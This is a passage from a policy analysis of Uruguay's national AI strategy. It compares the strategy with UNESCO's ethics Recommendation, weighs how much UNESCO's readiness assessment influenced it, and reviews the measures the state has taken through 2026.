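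Many of the actions start with verbs such as "promote" or "strengthen", which makes it hard to tell when the state has completed them. Agesic left deadlines, responsible institutions, targets and indicators to the roadmap, so the strategy itself lacks the measurable objectives and named responsibilities that Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay had requested. Once the roadmap exists, the institutions are supposed to report progress every six months through a public monitoring tool, and there will be a mid-term review.

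The new strategy's ten principles cover well-being and sustainable development, democracy, human rights, equity, personal data, transparency, accountability, reliability and safety, responsible innovation, and the participation of multiple stakeholders. They apply to companies as well as the state, which is the main change from the 2020 strategy. Some are quite detailed. The equity principle, for instance, covers both bias in algorithms and people's tendency to trust them too much.

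However, Agesic states that the principles create no legal obligation beyond those in existing law. They only specify minimum measures and practices for complying with it. Under the human rights principle, for example, humans must always oversee decisions that AI makes or supports. A company that ignored this would break the law only if another rule required the oversight. The data protection law gives people some protection through a right not to be subject to automated systems that affect them significantly.

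### Where UNESCO appears in the text

Without the wording of the RAM's recommendations, it is impossible to tell which ones Agesic adopted. The next best evidence is the strategy's references to UNESCO, nearly all of which concern background or process. Agesic thanks UNESCO and CAF for technical cooperation, bases the principles on the Recommendation and the OECD's equivalent, and places the RAM in the diagnosis stage. It also mentions the RAM report but cites no findings from it. None of the 70 actions mentions UNESCO or the RAM. The closest is an action to join regional studies of AI's environmental risks. Those studies come from the roadmap that ministers approved in Montevideo.

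A comparison with the Recommendation itself is more informative, because the RAM examines whether a country is ready to apply it.

| Provision or topic in the Recommendation | Closest passage in the national strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | Line 1.2(a): agree nationally on unacceptable uses and consider bans or moratoria | Changed: no specific ban |
| Telling people when an algorithm has informed a decision | Principle 6: inform people about the use of AI and enable them to challenge results | Adopted |
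| Human control of life-and-death decisions | Principle 3: human oversight whenever AI makes or supports a decision | Changed: broader, but without this specific limit |
| A procedure for assessing ethical impact | Line 1.2(e): create frameworks for assessing and reducing harm to rights and the environment | Adopted as future work |
| Redress for harm | Principle 3 and line 1.1(b): remedies and effective complaint mechanisms | Adopted |
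| Legal responsibility never rests with an AI system | Principle 7: people and organisations in AI are responsible for it | Changed: no explicit exclusion |
| Gender | Lines 2.4(d) and 3.2(c): more women in technology degrees and AI research | Adopted |
| Environment | Lines 2.1(e) and 3.2(g): links to environmental policy, and research on impacts | Adopted, mostly as studies |
| Labour | Line 3.5: six actions on employment | Adopted |
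| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment tool | None | Absent |

"Adopted" here means only that the content matches. The strategy now covers labour, gender and the environment, which the 2020 version did not. It is weakest on prohibitions. UNESCO's member states had already agreed to reject social scoring and mass surveillance, yet Agesic treated unacceptable uses as a question Uruguay still had to discuss. On public security, line 1.2(c) calls for a balance between innovation and civil rights, which leaves room for surveillance systems that the Recommendation might rule out.

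Agesic does well on the RAM's national strategy questions about consultation and human rights, and it at least plans for monitoring. But it leaves some of the most practical questions unanswered. The strategy has no budget, and Agesic did not list costs among the items for the roadmap. The governance model is also undecided, since defining it is the first action under line 1.1.

### How much the RAM caused

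UNESCO probably had some influence on the strategy. It supported the revision from the start, its RAM consultant took part in the June 2023 roundtable, and Agesic used the RAM as one of its diagnostic tools. Seven of the strategy's ten principles also have close counterparts among the Recommendation's ten.

The timing limits how much of this could have come from the RAM report. Agesic released its draft for comment on 16 September 2024, and the report came out that October. The published report could therefore have influenced only the final edits, although Agesic may well have seen earlier results from the assessment. The report also came too late to explain the jump in Uruguay's governance score in the 2024 edition of ILIA, the regional index.

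Other organisations were also encouraging similar policies. CAF had its own tool for analysing the institutions that would govern AI and carry out the policy, so the governance axis may owe more to CAF's diagnosis than to UNESCO's. The OECD supplied the definitions of an AI system, its life cycle and the actors involved. Its principles also cover well-being, democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability, so the strategy's similarity to the Recommendation is weak evidence of UNESCO's influence in particular. Agesic also drew on the Council of Europe's convention and a UN General Assembly resolution from March 2024.

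Many of the measures also had supporters in Uruguay. Participants in the dialogue tables had already raised environmental sustainability, a national AI centre, controlled testing for start-ups and copyright, all of which are in the strategy. The RAM is more likely to have influenced the line on public purchasing of AI, because UNESCO asks about the subject in detail and made a similar recommendation to Chile, but this evidence is only suggestive.

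Without the RAM, Uruguay would probably still have had a national strategy with a similar structure. The assessment may have helped Agesic decide what to include, and UNESCO's involvement gave the process international credibility. Showing a stronger influence would require finding a recommendation that appears in the RAM report and the final strategy but not in Agesic's earlier drafts.

### What the state has done since

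By December 2026 the state had acted on several parts of the strategy. The table shows the line of the strategy closest to each measure, though a match doesn't prove that the strategy caused the measure.

| Measure | Closest line | Status | Documented origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory of AI in the state | 1.1(c) | Working since 2024 | Open-government plan |
| Strategic committee | 1.1(a) | Set up, with published minutes | Article 74 |
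| Council of Europe's AI convention | 1.3(c) | Signed | Observer role in drafting it |
| Controlled testing environments | 1.2(l) | Decree issued in December 2025 | Article 75 |
| Business council on AI ethics | 1.2(k) | Launched in May 2026 | UNESCO initiative |
| Training for departmental officials | 3.4(d) | Funded in July 2026 | Agreement with UNESCO |
| National AI centre | 3.2(a) | Launched and funded in September 2026 | Development bank loan |
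| AI for Good laboratory | 3.4(b) | Working | Government and Microsoft |
| Rules for AI in the state | 1.2(h) | Draft | Agesic proposal |

None of these has a documented link to the RAM, and the observatory clearly has a different origin. Agesic and the access-to-information unit promised it in Uruguay's open-government plan for 2021–2024, which started before UNESCO launched the RAM. The Open Government Partnership's *Informe de resultados del IRM* (2025) rated 18 of that plan's 29 commitments complete or substantially complete, but found significant results in only two.

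The observatory opened with a survey of AI in public bodies and a guide, Agesic's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024). In the survey, Agesic counted 27 cases, of which only eight were operating. Ceibal and the state insurance bank accounted for 12 of the 27. In the guide, Agesic asks public bodies to report what data trained each system, whether a person takes part in the final decision, and what difficulties arose. This information would be valuable, but reporting is voluntary, so the observatory could easily miss systems an agency would rather not discuss.

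The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty, so it could eventually have more legal force than anything from UNESCO. Uruguay has signed the convention but must ratify it before being bound. The Presidencia de Uruguay's decree on testing environments already has legal force. It sets minimum governance rules for innovative projects, especially in AI and data, that need regulatory exceptions, special authorisation or state sponsorship. Its value will depend on which projects apply and what exceptions they get.

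UNESCO's role is clearest in two smaller measures. *Uruguay a la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA* (Balsa, 2026) describes the business council launched on 24 May 2026 as a UNESCO initiative. Quanam, a technology company that attended an exploratory meeting, reports that Agesic, other public bodies and development banks took part. The council could help spread good practice, but the companies that volunteer for it are probably not the ones that most need supervision.

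The other measure is training in responsible AI for officials from all 19 departments. The Presidencia de Uruguay approved up to US$12,000, or about US$630 per department, for UNESCO's regional office to provide it. That might pay for a short course, but the training plan in the strategy is much broader and is meant to reach every level of the state, as well as legislators and the courts.

The RAM has also kept Uruguay in UNESCO's network. In June 2025, UNESCO invited Agesic to a forum in Bangkok for experts and countries that had applied the method, according to a resolution by Presidencia de Uruguay (2025). A year later, Uruguay was due to hand the chair of the regional working group to the Dominican Republic, at a summit that would also approve a roadmap for 2026–2027. The Presidencia considered it useful for Virginia Pardo to attend. These meetings give Agesic contacts and some standing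 abroad, but they don't show that the assessment changed anything in Uruguay.

The national AI centre is the largest investment of the group. According to la diaria's *Uruguay lanza Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), it started on 7 September 2026 with a US$10 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank for four and a half years. Diego Garagorry is its executive director and Matías Di Martino its scientific director. The centre will do research and develop prototypes for companies and the state, initially in areas such as health, education and agriculture. Garagorry's examples include detecting autism early and analysing satellite images.

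This is close to what the universities had discussed in 2023, although they wanted research instead of consultancy. A centre that takes on problems from companies and ministries will have to balance the two. The loan comes to about US$2.2 million a year, less than 5% of the national innovation agency's 2023 budget for promoting innovation. That is enough for a serious research group in a small country, but the centre will need other funding when the loan runs out.

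The government also runs the AI for Good laboratory with Microsoft, which had finished three projects and was working on five more by October 2026, according to *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial para mejorar procesos* (Barrios, 2026). The projects include pest detection, document processing and administrative procedures. Barrios also reported that Uruguay ranked third in the 2026 Latin American AI index. Uruguay held the same rank in 2023, so its position is not evidence that the strategy has moved the country ahead of its neighbours.

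The planned decree on AI in public administration may be the most important measure for citizens. Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial* reports that the decree would require the state to disclose when it uses AI. According to Magni, the draft would also have Agesic open channels for questions and complaints. Both provisions closely match the Recommendation and would turn parts of the strategy's principles into duties for public bodies.

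The disclosure rule would go further than the access-to-information law, which generally requires a person to know or suspect that an agency uses an algorithm before asking about it. A complaint channel would also help, provided Agesic can make other agencies respond.

Reports differed on how close the decree was to being signed. On 24 November, Magni wrote that Orsi would sign it. A day later, la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026) described a proposal that Agesic was still working on and planned to send to the executive. Agesic had already tested access to public services through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.
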